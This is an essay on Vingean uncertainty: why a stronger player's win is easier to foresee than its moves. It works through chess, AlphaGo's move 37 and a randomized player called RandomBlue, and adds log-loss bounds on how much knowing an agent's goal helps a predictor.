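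Kaufman writes that for decades it seemed obvious that a master with an extra rook could beat any machine. The people who thought so understood the rules and knew which side the machine was playing. But they had to see the games played to learn how well a much stronger player could do from a bad position, because working it out in advance would have required finding that player's moves themselves.

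### Track records and designs

Richard Kennaway, the commenter who compared Kasparov to a thermostat, said he would expect Kasparov to win because Kasparov's track record shows that he can beat ordinary masters. An Elo rating reduces a track record to a single number. An observer can use it without understanding how the player chooses moves or knowing much about chess.

A track record is a good guide only when conditions stay similar. Stockfish earned its rating in games it started with all its pieces, so titotal could not use that rating to calculate how well the program would play without a queen. The experts who backed Kasparov in 1997 could point to his win over Deep Blue the year before, but IBM had improved the machine since then.

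Deep Blue's programmers also knew its design. The program explored a tree of possible moves and replies, assigned values to the positions it reached, and chose the move that led to the best position it could force. According to Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, knowing this gave them a justified but abstract belief that Deep Blue was trying to win and was reasoning effectively towards that end. They could hold this belief before the machine had played a game. However, the design was better evidence of Deep Blue's goal than of the size of its advantage, so they had to have it play Kasparov to find out whether it would beat him.

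*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) uses chess to illustrate what it is like to lack this sort of knowledge. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe, writing about a supposed chess-playing machine called the Mechanical Turk, argued that no real machine could play chess. He reasoned that each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no particular chess move has to follow from the position. In 1950, the mathematician Claude Shannon described an ideal way for a machine to choose moves by working backwards through the tree of possible games. No computer could carry this out in full, but it explained how a mechanical procedure could aim at checkmate without anyone fixing the moves beforehand.

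### Trusting a successor

Someone designing an agent more capable than themselves has to rely on this abstract kind of knowledge. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares use the term "Vingean reflection" for an agent's reasoning about a more intelligent successor, or a future version of itself, without predicting its actions in detail. Their abstract appears in *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

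Vingean reflection also comes up in ordinary life. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of planning a driving route to a new city without planning each step you will take. You trust your future self to handle the rest. A chess player who decides to think for another minute expects it to help, but can't know in advance what those thoughts will be.

Instead of checking the successor's actions one by one, the designer can try to prove a general statement:

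For every action a, if the successor takes a, then a serves the goal.

The statement covers every action the successor might take without identifying which one it will choose. To prove the statement, a designer might build a successor that acts only after proving that the action serves the goal. The designer then needs to be sure that the successor's proofs are sound.

This is difficult if both use the same system of logic. By Löb's theorem, a consistent system can prove "if I can prove this statement, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. The designer would therefore need its own proof for each action, which is the case-by-case checking it was trying to avoid. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

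Demski and Garrabrant also describe the opposite danger. An agent that trusts its future selves without good reason can put off a task forever, because each day it expects a later self to do it. The existing results avoid both problems only for limited kinds of agent, such as those that look for an acceptable result instead of the best one. Fallenstein and Soares think real agents are unlikely to act entirely on formal proofs. They chose to study proofs because the standard theory of rational choice, expected utility maximization, doesn't capture the problem. It assumes an agent that knows all the consequences of its beliefs, and such an agent could work out what its successor would do.

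### Does the asymmetry mark intelligence?

The results of the pinball and the thermostat are easier to predict than their steps, though neither is intelligent. This is a reason to doubt that there is anything special about predicting an outcome without the moves.

The pinball example drew the most replies in the comments on *Belief in Intelligence*. One commenter argued that we do think about the ball's path, but so quickly that we don't notice. The ball can roll further down from almost anywhere on the table, and it stops at the drain. If you raised or blocked the drain, you would expect the ball to end up somewhere else, but if you blocked Kasparov's favourite line of attack, you would expect him to find another way to win.

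Another commenter observed that water doesn't flow uphill a little so that it can flow downhill a lot later. Chess players do accept a loss now for a larger gain later when they sacrifice a piece. Someone objected that superfluids, which flow without friction, also climb in this way. The reply was that even superfluids never jump to a higher energy state in order to reach a lower one.

Another defence of the pinball was that nature is always optimizing, since it maximizes entropy, or disorder. The best reply was that being 99.9999% sure the final state will belong to a class shows no knowledge if that class contains 99.9999% of all possible states. For a forecast of the outcome to be useful, therefore, many trajectories must lead to that outcome, but it must be unlikely to happen if nobody steers towards it. The pinball fails the second condition because it will reach the drain even if it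 bounces at random. A win against a grandmaster meets it because random moves would almost never produce one.

One reader noted that when a skilled person plays pinball, you can predict that the ball won't fall straight into the drain. The player is an agent, so this prediction depends on their goal and ability, just like the one about Kasparov.

The thermostat is harder to dismiss, because it does steer. Kennaway wrote that when varying actions produce a steady result, we can tell that a control system is at work even if we can't see inside it. In his human example, several readers of the blog had said they would attend a meeting on Saturday, and he predicted that most of them had turned up, although he didn't know where they had started from or how they had travelled.

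One commenter replied that Kennaway was making Yudkowsky's point, since Yudkowsky had only said that we *ordinarily* predict things by running a model forward step by step. Kennaway disagreed that this was ordinary. It doesn't work for thermostats, which are not intelligent, and he said astronomers don't do it for planets either. They start with an equation for a body's orbit around the sun and correct for the pull of other bodies, so they can calculate a future position without calculating the ones in between.

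He was right that the asymmetry alone isn't a sign of intelligence. But the heating is unpredictable for a different reason from Kasparov's moves. You could say what the heating will do next if you knew the room temperature and the thermostat's setting, whereas you can see the same chessboard as Kasparov and still not know what he will play.

The airport drive is closer to the thermostat in this respect. The passenger can't predict the turns mainly because he doesn't know the city, and with a good map he could probably guess most of them. We can test whether our uncertainty comes from an agent being more capable than we are by asking whether we would still be uncertain if we knew everything it knew about its situation.

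### Agency that depends on the observer

In 2022, Abram Demski proposed a notion of agency based on this kind of uncertainty, called Vingean agency. Suppose Bob believes that Alice knows everything he knows and perhaps more. He may not share her goals, but he expects her to pursue them at least as well as his own best plan would. Since he can't predict her actions, he can narrow down what will happen only by considering what would be good or bad for her goals.

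We usually explain what agents do by their beliefs as well as their goals. Demski argued that Bob gains little from modeling Alice's beliefs separately, because he doesn't think she is wrong about anything. His best estimate of her beliefs is his own beliefs. If he knows that she wants cheese and sees her turn left, he can conclude that there is probably cheese on the left, without tracking where she thinks it is.

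This only works if Alice knows everything Bob knows. A world-class poker player knows far more about poker than you do but hasn't seen your cards. To predict what that player will do, you have to remember that they may be wrong about your hand.

Demski was most interested in what happens when Bob learns enough, or can calculate quickly enough, to work out Alice's actions in advance. Bob then no longer needs to understand her through her goals, and her Vingean agency disappears, even though she may not have changed. Demski's example was the ants in his house. He knows how they find food, so they have very little Vingean agency for him, but it is usually easier to think of them as creatures that simply find the food.

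The traditional theory of rational choice assumes an observer who already knows all of an agent's decisions, including those it would make in situations that never arise, and describes those decisions using probabilities and preferences. Demski worried that this perspective leaves out an important part of what we mean by an agent, because an observer who already knows every decision has no Vingean uncertainty.

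One critic didn't see why this was a problem, since every useful abstraction stops being useful once you can calculate everything beneath it. You can predict that a helium balloon will rise by comparing the densities of helium and air or, with enough computing power, by adding up the forces from all the molecules. The second method doesn't make density a suspect idea, and the critic saw no reason to treat agency differently.

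Demski replied that he was concerned with the theory we use to describe agents. Expected utility theory is the best-developed account of agency, but it makes no empirical predictions on its own and has no clear connection to other ideas about optimization that ought to be related to it. He compared this to studying entropy without allowing any uncertainty. You could know where every atom in a balloon was and see the balloon swell in warm air, but you couldn't connect the atoms to the temperature. He thought theories of agency had a similar gap because they left out the observer's uncertainty.

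This answers the objection fairly well. The critic showed that an idea can be useful even if it disappears under close inspection. Demski could agree, since he wanted a theory that explained why the idea was useful to observers with limited knowledge.

Demski was less certain about another challenge. Suppose Alice has just invented general relativity and Bob is a mediocre physicist. He knows that she believes space and time are relative, but he doesn't understand what this means, so he still has to use Newton's physics to make predictions. Demski first answered that Bob can accept Alice's statement as true without understanding it, so he still doesn't need a separate account of her beliefs. He then thought of a harder case, in which Alice fills a whiteboard with unfamiliar mathematics. Bob can learn that she often writes a particular Greek letter, but only as a fact about Alice, because he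 can't get this from his own ideas about what would be a good thing to do.

Stockfish's poor record at predicting Lichess players' moves suggests that Bob could not predict Alice's moves just by becoming better than her at the game. He would also have to learn which mistakes she tends to make, which he didn't need to know while he believed she made none.

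## A player that draws its moves from your forecasts

In October 2008, Yudkowsky described an imaginary chess player that he could easily beat, even though its next move is exactly as hard to predict as Kasparov's. He pictured himself in a box, receiving chess positions and writing down how likely Kasparov was to play each legal move. A computer would draw a move at random using those probabilities, so a move he thought 10% likely would come up 10% of the time.

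In Arbital's version, Deep Blue replaces Kasparov, and the randomized player is called RandomBlue. Suppose RandomBlue draws each move from the probabilities you gave for Deep Blue's next move. You then give the same probabilities for both players' moves in every position, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. Your probabilities for the moves therefore can't contain everything you believe about where those moves will lead.

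Yudkowsky expected the randomized player to play far worse than he did, even though it was supposed to imitate Kasparov. He makes the best move he can find, but the randomized player makes that move only with the probability he assigns to Kasparov choosing it, which is seldom high.

### Ten positions with three moves each

Suppose a game depends on ten critical positions, and the moves between them are easy. In each position, three moves look plausible to you, but only one keeps the win, and the strong player always finds it. You can't tell the three apart, so you give each a probability of 1/3. Your forecasts are calibrated, because the strong player makes one in three of the moves you label "1/3".

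The strong player wins every time. RandomBlue wins only if it picks the winning move ten times in a row, which has a probability of (1/3)^10, or 1 in 59,049.

This number can also be calculated from log loss. Your log loss is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits on each of the strong player's critical moves, or about 15.85 bits for all ten, and 2^(−15.85) is about 1 in 59,000. Whenever only one line of play wins, RandomBlue's chance of winning is 2^(−L), where L is your total log loss on that line in bits. Most real games can be won in many ways, which improves RandomBlue's chances.

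Now suppose you understand the game much better and assign 80% probability to the winning move in all ten positions. Your loss on each move is only about 0.32 bits, but RandomBlue still wins about 11% of its games (0.8^10).

Even that overstates RandomBlue's chances, because if you gave the winning move 80% every time, your favourite would always be right and your forecasts would be underconfident. Suppose instead that your favourite is the winning move in 80% of critical positions, and that you always give it 80% and split the rest equally between the other two moves. RandomBlue then finds the winning move 66% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 from the positions where your favourite is right, plus 0.2 × 0.1 from the others), so it wins 0.66^10 of its games, or about 1.6%. You would win about 11% by playing your favourite every time, which is why Yudkowsky expected to be stronger than a player that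 drew from his forecasts.

### Forecasts that contradict each other

In the first version of the example, you are nearly certain that the strong player will win. But if you multiply your probabilities for the ten winning moves, you get 1 in 59,049. In chess these forecasts contradict each other, because the complete list of moves settles who won. The probability of a win must equal the total probability of all the trajectories that end in one:

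P(win) = Σ P(trajectory), summed over the winning trajectories.

A coherent predictor's probabilities for moves, trajectories and outcomes jointly obey the rules of probability. If it assigns probability 1 to Deep Blue winning, it must put all its probability on trajectories that Deep Blue wins. You could generate a rollout by drawing a move from its forecasts, adding the move to the game record, and repeating this for both sides until the game ends. Deep Blue's side would win every rollout.

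Yudkowsky explained that he is a bounded predictor because he is not logically omniscient, and that he has no list of probabilities for whole games. If each side had 30 legal moves at every turn, a list covering games of 40 moves per side would need about 10^118 entries.

A bounded predictor can still notice that something is wrong with its forecasts. In the ten-position game the multiplication is easy, and in real chess you could let RandomBlue play a few hundred games and watch it lose. But this doesn't tell you how to fix the forecasts, because you know only that one of the three moves should have a probability far above 1/3, not which one.

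Until you can work out which moves win, forcing the forecasts to agree would make them worse. If you picked one of the three moves at random and gave it 100%, your log loss would be infinite whenever you were wrong, which would be two thirds of the time. If you lowered your forecast of a win to 1 in 59,049, your loss would be 15.85 bits when the strong player won, instead of almost zero.

A bookmaker who knew the winning line could take your money, though. She could sell you a ticket for almost $1 that pays $1 if the strong player departs from that line, because your forecasts for the moves make a departure nearly certain. She could also sell you a ticket for 99 cents that pays $1 if the strong player wins. The strong player wins only by following the line, so exactly one ticket will pay, and you will have spent about $1.99 to get $1 back.

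### The locksmith

You can consistently give two players' moves the same probabilities and still expect different results. Suppose a safe has ten dials with three settings each, and a locksmith knows the combination but you don't. You give each setting of each dial a probability of 1/3, yet you are certain that she will open the safe. Someone who set each dial at random using your probabilities would open it, on average, once in 59,049 attempts.

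These beliefs are coherent. There are 59,049 possible combinations, and whichever is right, the locksmith will enter it and the safe will open. Adding up all the cases gives 100% for the safe opening and 1/3 for each setting. You can't do the same for the chess game, because the rules you already know determine which line wins. With enough time you could work out the winning moves from those rules, whereas you couldn't work out the combination just by thinking.

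In both examples, the expert's choices depend on something you don't know, such as which move wins or which setting is correct. The randomized player makes each choice as often as you expect the expert to, but its choices have no connection to the right answer.

One commenter on Yudkowsky's post thought that the chess puzzle, too, was best treated as a case of one side having more information. The commenter argued that if the other side of a bet may know more than you, the only way to avoid losing money is to refuse some bets. The reply was that anyone who does this will also turn down combinations of bets that guarantee a profit. No real agent has enough computing power to reason perfectly, but it still loses something by falling short. Someone else pointed out that perfect reasoning would have a downside too, because the computation uses energy.

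### Determined moves that look random

In information theory, entropy is the average log loss of the best possible forecast. Deep Blue's next move therefore has zero entropy for anyone who knows its program and the state of its computation, even if they couldn't work out the move in time.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define a measure of uncertainty that takes limited computation into account. They consider every program that can assign probabilities to some data within a given time limit, and choose the one with the smallest total of

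length of the program + average log loss on the data,

both in bits. The second term, for the chosen program, is the data's time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to a predictor with that much time. The first term is the data's "epiplexity", which measures how much structure such a predictor can learn.

A pseudorandom number generator is an extreme example. It is a deterministic program that stretches a short random seed into a long string of bits that no reasonably fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. If it stretches 256 bits into a million, the ordinary entropy of the output is at most 256 bits. But Finzi and colleagues prove that, for any reasonably fast predictor, the time-bounded entropy is close to the full length of the output. The epiplexity stays close to a small constant, because there is almost nothing to learn. These results assume that secure generators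 exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.

Chess moves are less random than that, since even weak predictors get many of them right. The researchers also studied some cases in between by training language models on simple rules for updating a row of 64 black and white cells. The models saw a row and had to predict what it would look like 48 steps later. They learned one rule almost immediately and made no progress on another, called rule 30, although it is just as simple to state. They kept improving on a third, rule 54, as they used more computation. Predicting strong players' moves is probably most like predicting rule 54, since making Maia-3 larger improved its predictions of those moves.

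Limited computation can also force a predictor to be incoherent. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from their product is hard. A coherent predictor must give the primes and their product the same joint probability whichever it predicts first. Finzi and colleagues study certain functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Assuming such functions exist, they prove that any fast predictor that does well in the easy direction must give different joint probabilities in the two directions for some inputs, and that the gap grows with the size of the problem.

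They also compared two ways of presenting chess games to language models. Some models received the moves followed by the final board, which can be worked out from the moves. Others received the final board first and then had to predict the moves that led to it. For a predictor with unlimited computation, the total log loss would be the same in either order, because both versions contain the same information. The researchers estimated a higher time-bounded entropy when the board came first. The difference disappeared when the models had very little computation, probably because the models had learned only superficial patterns common to both versions.

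### What to conclude from a surprising move

When Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you should usually expect to lose sooner, whereas the same move from RandomBlue should make you expect to win sooner.

Arbital derives this from how Deep Blue chooses. Suppose you expected move x, but Deep Blue plays z. It must have rated z above every other legal move, including x. You may have overrated x, but that alone wouldn't explain why Deep Blue preferred z to all the others. Most likely, z is much better than you realized. When RandomBlue plays z, its choice isn't evidence of how good z is, so you have no reason to change your low opinion of the move.

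For example, suppose a player can either sacrifice the queen or make a quiet move. You think the sacrifice has a 2% chance of winning by force and otherwise loses. Deep Blue will play it only if it works, so you give it a probability of 2%, and RandomBlue plays it 2% of the time. In a thousand positions like this, Deep Blue sacrifices about 20 times and is right every time. RandomBlue also sacrifices about 20 times, but usually in the wrong positions, so on average fewer than one of its sacrifices works.

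Suppose also that after the quiet move you would give Deep Blue a 90% chance of winning and RandomBlue 50%. Your estimates then change as follows.

| | Deep Blue's chance of winning | RandomBlue's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 90.2% | 49% |
| After the quiet move | 90% | 50% |
| After the sacrifice | 100% | 2% |

The quiet move makes you slightly less confident in Deep Blue, because it tells you that the sacrifice didn't work.

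Real players fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose a grandmaster plays the sacrifice whenever it works, and also by mistake in 1% of the positions where it doesn't. If you see the grandmaster play it, the chance that it works is

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 67%.

For a weaker player who makes this mistake 20% of the time, the chance is only about 9%. A surprising move is therefore a good sign for the player only if you already think such mistakes are rare. One commenter made a similar point about an opponent who moves at random. You can't predict this opponent's next move, but the more the moves surprise you, the surer you become that you will win.

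In the first game of his 1997 match against Deep Blue, Kasparov may have mistaken a random move for deep strategy. According to The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, one of the machine's designers said that a glitch had stopped it from selecting any of the moves it had analysed, so it played one at random. Kasparov won the game, but the writer Nate Silver has argued that the move badly shook his confidence. Andy Boyd of the University of Houston, who recounts Silver's argument, adds that we will never fully know how the move affected Kasparov's play.

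For that one move, Kasparov was facing something like RandomBlue. If the designer's account is right, Kasparov's conclusion was wrong, but it was sensible for someone who didn't know about the bug.

### AlphaGo's move 37

The best-known surprising move by a machine comes from the board game Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. Move 37 of the second game, played by AlphaGo, astonished people who knew Go well. Google wrote in a post after the match that the move had a 1 in 10,000 chance "of being played by a human".

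Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page says instead that the move had a 1 in 10,000 chance "of being used". That could easily be taken to mean that AlphaGo was very unlikely to play the move, or that the move was a lucky shot. Google's wording is clearer because it identifies the number as an estimate of what a person would do in that position, rather than a forecast of AlphaGo's play or the probability that the move was good.

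AlphaGo could estimate this because its developers first trained it on expert human games. One neural network, the policy network, suggested moves, and another, the value network, predicted the winner. The program combined them with a search through possible continuations. In *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, Bailey reasons that the move must have had a very high "action value", the program's estimate of how well it would turn out, to make up for the low probability that a human would play it.

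A player that drew its moves from the human forecast would choose move 37 in that position about once in 10,000 tries. As a forecast of AlphaGo's play, those probabilities would have had a log loss of about 13.3 bits on this move. Around 325 of the Go board's 361 points were still empty, and someone who knew only the rules could have done better by giving each of them an equal chance, for a log loss of about 8.3 bits.

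AlphaGo won that game, but Lee won the fourth after playing a move that Google also gave a 1 in 10,000 chance. After the fifth game, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis (2016) described in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* an early AlphaGo move that looked like a mistake but might have been a creative new idea. Commentators kept changing their minds about who was ahead until close to the end, when AlphaGo won.

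Move 37 is also an example chosen after the fact. If AlphaGo had lost the second game, people might have remembered the same move as a blunder.

### Would a good forecaster expect terrible moves?

Yudkowsky wrote that his randomized player would sometimes make dreadful moves that the real Kasparov never would, such as opening by pushing the pawn in front of the king's knight two squares. Several readers objected that if he knew Kasparov would never play the move, he should have given it a probability of zero, and then the computer would never play it either. One reader compared his claim to Moore's paradox, the oddity of saying "it's raining, but I don't believe it is".

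The objection holds for the opening move but not for the queen sacrifice. Every game starts from the same position and Kasparov's openings are on record, so a good forecaster would give that opening move almost no chance. But a forecaster who can't tell when the queen sacrifice works has to give it a 2% chance, because that is how often Deep Blue plays it. The randomized player will then blunder even if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

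Other readers questioned the word "calibrated", since it applies even to someone who gives every legal move the same probability. One reader found this facile and used a coin that lands heads 99% of the time to show how fragile the definition was. Always giving heads and tails 50% each counts as perfect calibration, but always giving heads 49.9% and tails 50.1% is terrible calibration, because the "49.9%" predictions come true 99% of the time.

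Someone suggested comparing how surprised you are, in bits, with how surprised you expected to be. This removes the sudden jump, but the first reader found that it lets through other bad forecasts. Suppose three results happen 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. A forecaster who predicts 45%, 45% and 10% will, on average, be exactly as surprised as they expected, even though they give the two most common results the same probability.

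A better suggestion was that forecasts are calibrated if nobody could systematically improve them by seeing the numbers without the questions. Equal guesses pass this test, so they count as calibrated. The argument about RandomBlue holds however this dispute turns out, because it depends on the forecaster being unable to pick out the good moves. Careful forecasts from a strong amateur have the same problem, though less severely.

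### Kasparov drawing from his own forecasts

One commenter asked what would happen if Kasparov supplied the forecasts himself. You would show him every position, ask how likely he would be to play each move, and let a computer draw its move from his answers. The commenter was sure that this computer player would crush any amateur but wondered whether it would be as strong as Kasparov. If he could play perfectly, he would give 100% to a correct move every time, and the two would be equally strong. Someone else replied that otherwise the computer would occasionally draw a bad move, which would usually be enough for the real Kasparov to beat it.

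The answer probably depends on how long Kasparov has to think about each position. If he has as long as he would in a game, he can decide on his move and give it nearly 100% probability. If he has ten seconds, he will have to give some probability to moves he would reject with more time, and the computer will sometimes play them.

Another reader noticed that a player built from your forecasts of your own moves should beat one built from your forecasts of Kasparov's, even though the second is meant to copy a world champion. You know your own play well, so the first player would play much as you do. Similarly, a program that traded shares by drawing from its forecasts of an expert trader's orders might do worse than one with simple rules of its own.

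Someone also suspected that the randomized player is weak because it chooses one move at a time, so it might start one plan and switch to another on the next move. The reply was that most chess programs of the time had no lasting plan either, and they could compete with the best human players. Switching plans may weaken the player, but it can't be the whole explanation, because RandomBlue also loses the ten-position game, where each position has a single correct move and there are no plans to switch between.

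### Is this Knightian uncertainty?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo treats Vingean uncertainty as part of a broader problem, Knightian uncertainty. Named after the economist Frank Knight, this is uncertainty that a single probability can't capture. Ngo begins with the standard method for choosing chess moves, which assumes that both sides will find the best play. This works perfectly with unlimited computation. But the method doesn't account for the possibility that an opponent has seen something the player missed, which a player with limited computation has to consider.

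He proposes judging a position partly by the fact that your opponent chose to let you reach it. He compares this to a model of how dealers set prices. A dealer who receives an order to buy a share should suspect that the buyer knows something good about the company, so the asking price should be what the share is worth given that someone wants to buy it. Similarly, an opponent who offers you a queen may know something about the position.

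How suspicious you should be depends on what else the opponent could have done. A queen sacrifice is probably a trap if they had several good moves available, but it is much weaker evidence of one if they were losing whatever they played. Ngo saw that this makes his proposal hard to carry out, because every position's value now depends on alternatives throughout the tree of possible games. Someone who could examine the whole tree wouldn't need to guess what the opponent had seen.

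He thought it was more promising to start with positions you can judge reliably. If you can see a checkmate in one move, your opponent has almost certainly blundered, and you can play it without worrying about a hidden plan. In other positions, you might use a range such as "45% to 65%" instead of a single estimate.

Nate Soares has defended ordinary probabilities against this kind of view. In a passage quoted in Ngo's 2023 post *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, Soares agrees that people should expect surprises and often be less confident. But he says he already knows how to do this and does not think it requires giving up probabilities.

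Ranges may be a good way to describe uncertainty about a difficult position, but they are less helpful for explaining RandomBlue. In the ten-position game, you can easily choose a single number for each forecast, and both numbers are accurate, since the strong player makes each plausible move a third of the time and wins every game. Replacing 1/3 with a range wouldn't tell you which move wins, and a player that drew its moves using any probabilities in that range would still lose.

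## What knowing the goal is worth to a model scored on every move

A language model trained on game records pays a log loss on everything it predicts, so we can work out how much of its score depends on knowing who will win. If a chess record lists the moves and then the result, the chain rule of probability splits the loss like this:

loss on the record = sum of the losses on the moves + loss on the result, given the moves.

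In a hypothetical game of forty moves, a predictor with an average loss of 1.5 bits per move has a loss of 60 bits on the moves. If it gives the actual result a 90% probability, the result adds 0.15 bits. For a second predictor that is equally good at the moves but gives the result only a 50% probability, the result adds 1 bit, for a total of 61 bits instead of 60.15. The second predictor could make up the difference by reducing its loss on each move by about 0.02 bits.

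The 90% in this example is a forecast made after the last move, so the score doesn't depend directly on what the predictor expected at the start. If a game ends in checkmate, the moves determine the result, and a predictor that can follow the board gets almost no penalty on it, even if it would have predicted the wrong winner at the start. Yudkowsky was confident before the game began that Kasparov would win, but he would get no direct credit for that if he were scored on a record like this.

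The same arithmetic applies to stories. Finzi and colleagues quote an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, about a murder mystery that names the criminal at the end. A model that can predict the name must have worked out who did it. But with eight equally likely suspects, working it out reduces the training penalty by only three bits, while the novel's other words add hundreds of thousands. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* made the general point that people care about a tiny part of any text, whereas the training penalty counts all of it equally.

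Developers who want a chess model to forecast results usually train it to do so as a separate task. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained a model called Allie to predict, at every turn, the next move, how long the player would think, and who would win. Its forecasts of the winner tracked the actual results about as closely as Stockfish's evaluations did. Maia-3 also predicts the result from every position, although Monroe and colleagues weighted this part of the training penalty at only a tenth.

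### The most that a label can save

Now suppose that someone tells the predictor the result before the first move. Write q for the predictor's probabilities. If the predictor is coherent, the moves must be at least as probable as the moves and the result together:

q(moves) ≥ q(result) × q(moves given result).

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides and rearranging gives

loss on the moves without the label − loss with the label ≤ −log₂ q(result).

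If the predictor gave Kasparov a 90% chance of winning, learning that he won can therefore save it at most 0.15 bits over the whole game. Learning that he lost could save up to 3.3 bits, because the predictor would then expect mistakes it had thought unlikely. If its 90% forecasts are calibrated and there are no draws, the average saving is at most 0.47 bits per game.

The exact saving is log₂ of q(result given moves) / q(result). It reaches its maximum when the moves determine the result. It can be negative if, for example, White runs out of time in a winning position, because the label "Black wins" would have led the predictor to expect bad moves that White didn't make.

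Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, trained a chess model on 1.07 billion Lichess games. White won 49.1% of them, Black won 44.7%, and 6.2% were draws. For a coherent predictor that starts from those percentages, a result label can save at most about 1.27 bits per game on average. The games averaged 66.5 half-moves (single turns by one player), so the limit is about 0.02 bits per half-move.

The same argument applies to goals, with q(goal) in place of q(result). If you think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that Kasparov has decided to let his nephew win, learning that he has can save you at most about 10 bits. If an agent might have any of a million equally likely goals, learning which one it has can save at most about 20 bits, however long the trajectory is.

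The limit doesn't grow with the length of the trajectory because the moves reveal the goal. Once Kasparov has given away his queen and both rooks, a predictor that wasn't told about the arrangement will have guessed it, so the label adds almost nothing to predictions of his later moves.

A coherent predictor learns as much about the label from the moves, on average, as it learns about the moves from the label. We can therefore learn something about the value of a skill label by trying to guess it from the moves. In *Predicting Human Chess Moves*, Zhong, Huang and Greenberg (2025) divided Lichess games into seven groups by rating and trained a simple model on each. The models used only the previous four half-moves and had no representation of the board. The researchers guessed a game's group by choosing the model with the lowest total loss on that game.

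The models picked the right group out of seven 31.7% of the time using the first 16 half-moves, but only 26.8% of the time using the first 100. Random guessing would be right 14.3% of the time. Identifying one of seven equally common groups takes 2.8 bits, and the models recovered only part of that. A model that could follow the board would probably recover more.

### Stating the goal and finding the moves

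The bound applies only to the bits you save by learning what the goal is. Working out which moves achieve it can save far more. In the ten-position game described earlier, you were already nearly certain that the strong player would win, so being told this saves almost nothing, while working out the winning moves would save all 15.85 bits.

In the airport drive, a passenger uses a map to predict turns, as a chess observer uses calculation to predict moves. Suppose the route has 20 junctions with three exits each. Without a map, a passenger can't tell the exits apart except at the last two junctions, where signs point to the airport. A passenger who knows the destination and can use a map or a sign assigns 90% probability to the correct exit. Before hearing the destination, the passenger considers 1,000 places equally likely.

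| What the passenger has | Log loss over the drive |
|---|---|
| Neither the destination nor a map | 31.7 bits |
| The destination only | 28.8 bits |
| A map only | At most 13.0 bits |
| Both | 3.0 bits |

The third figure comes from the bound. A coherent passenger with a map can lose at most 10 bits more if they don't know the destination than if they do.

The destination takes one word to state, but without a map that word saves only 2.9 bits, because it is hard to work out the moves from the goal. In chess, everyone effectively has the map, since the rules determine which moves win, but finding those moves takes a lot of computation.

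A predictor with limited computation can gain more from a hint than the bound allows, because the bound assumes coherence. For example, the 256-bit seed of the pseudorandom generator described earlier can save a coherent predictor at most 256 bits, but it saves a predictor too limited to try every seed almost all of the million output bits.

Finzi and colleagues saw something similar on a small scale. They trained language models to apply four steps of rule 30, the hard-to-predict rule mentioned earlier, to a row of 32 cells with some of the starting cells hidden. If h cells are hidden, there are 2^h possible starting rows, and the best achievable loss is h bits. The models reached that loss, but the computation they needed grew exponentially with h, as if they were checking every possible row. Until a model reaches that loss, its loss is more than h bits, so revealing the h hidden cells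 could reduce it by more than h bits.

Information can also be available but unusable. Another commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* imagined a version of rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. The message fully determines the move, but if you can't break the encryption, you will still win only a third of the time.

### Where the goal narrows down the next move

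Knowing the goal helps most when it is easy to see which action serves it. Yudkowsky knew his friend was driving to the airport, but on the far side of the city he didn't know which turn led there. On the final approach road, with the terminal in sight and a sign over the left-hand lane, he could predict the next turn with near certainty. A hitchhiker who thought they might be going on to the next town would have been less sure.

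The chess equivalent is a position with thirty legal moves, all but one of which allow checkmate on the next turn. An observer who knows the player wants to avoid losing can find the one move that doesn't by looking one turn ahead.

Knowing the goal also lets a predictor rule out pointless actions. The friend won't drive three times round a roundabout, and a chess player who wants to win won't give away a queen for nothing. A predictor that gives 30 legal moves equal probability has a loss of 4.9 bits. If it can dismiss 20 of them as pointless, its loss falls to 3.3 bits. Over forty such moves, it saves about 63 bits.

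This doesn't break the bound, which compares the same predictor with and without the label. The predictor that gives all 30 moves equal probability has no information about how people who want to win behave, and a label can't supply it. A model trained on millions of chess games already has that information, and usually predicts moves as if both players are trying to win.

Moves near a visible target seem to be easier to predict. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy rose as games went on and jumped in the last part. Allie correctly predicted 86.9% of pawn promotions and 92.0% of moves that repeated a position for the third time, which allows a player to claim a draw, compared with 55.7% of all moves. These percentages cover only cases where the player made such a move, so they don't show how often Allie predicted one when the player made a different move.

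Zhong and colleagues' simpler models were least accurate around half-move 50. The researchers attribute this to the wider choice of reasonable moves in the middle of a game. Late positions often have fewer pieces and therefore fewer legal moves, so accuracy might rise even for a model that ignored goals.

### Records that put the result first

Many records give the result before the steps that led to it. The header of a chess file may list the players' names, ratings and the result before the first move. News stories often start with what happened and then explain how, and scientific papers usually summarize their findings in the first paragraph.

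For a coherent predictor, the order makes no difference to the total loss:

loss on the result + loss on the moves given the result = loss on the moves + loss on the result given the moves.

Putting the result in the header changes which forecasts training scores, because the model then has to predict the winner before seeing any moves. If the players' names come before the result, the model can improve its score by using what it has learned about Kasparov being stronger than Mr. G. It still gains or loses only about one bit from this forecast.

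For real models, the order can also affect the total, as it did with the chess records that began with the final board. Finzi and colleagues cite several studies in which language models predicted English better from left to right than in reverse. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* gives the more extreme example of a list that puts each product of two primes before the primes themselves, so a model reading from left to right has to factor the product to predict the primes.

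Predicting moves after "White wins" is a different task from predicting them without it. The probability of a White move becomes

q(move given win) = q(move) × q(win given move) / q(win).

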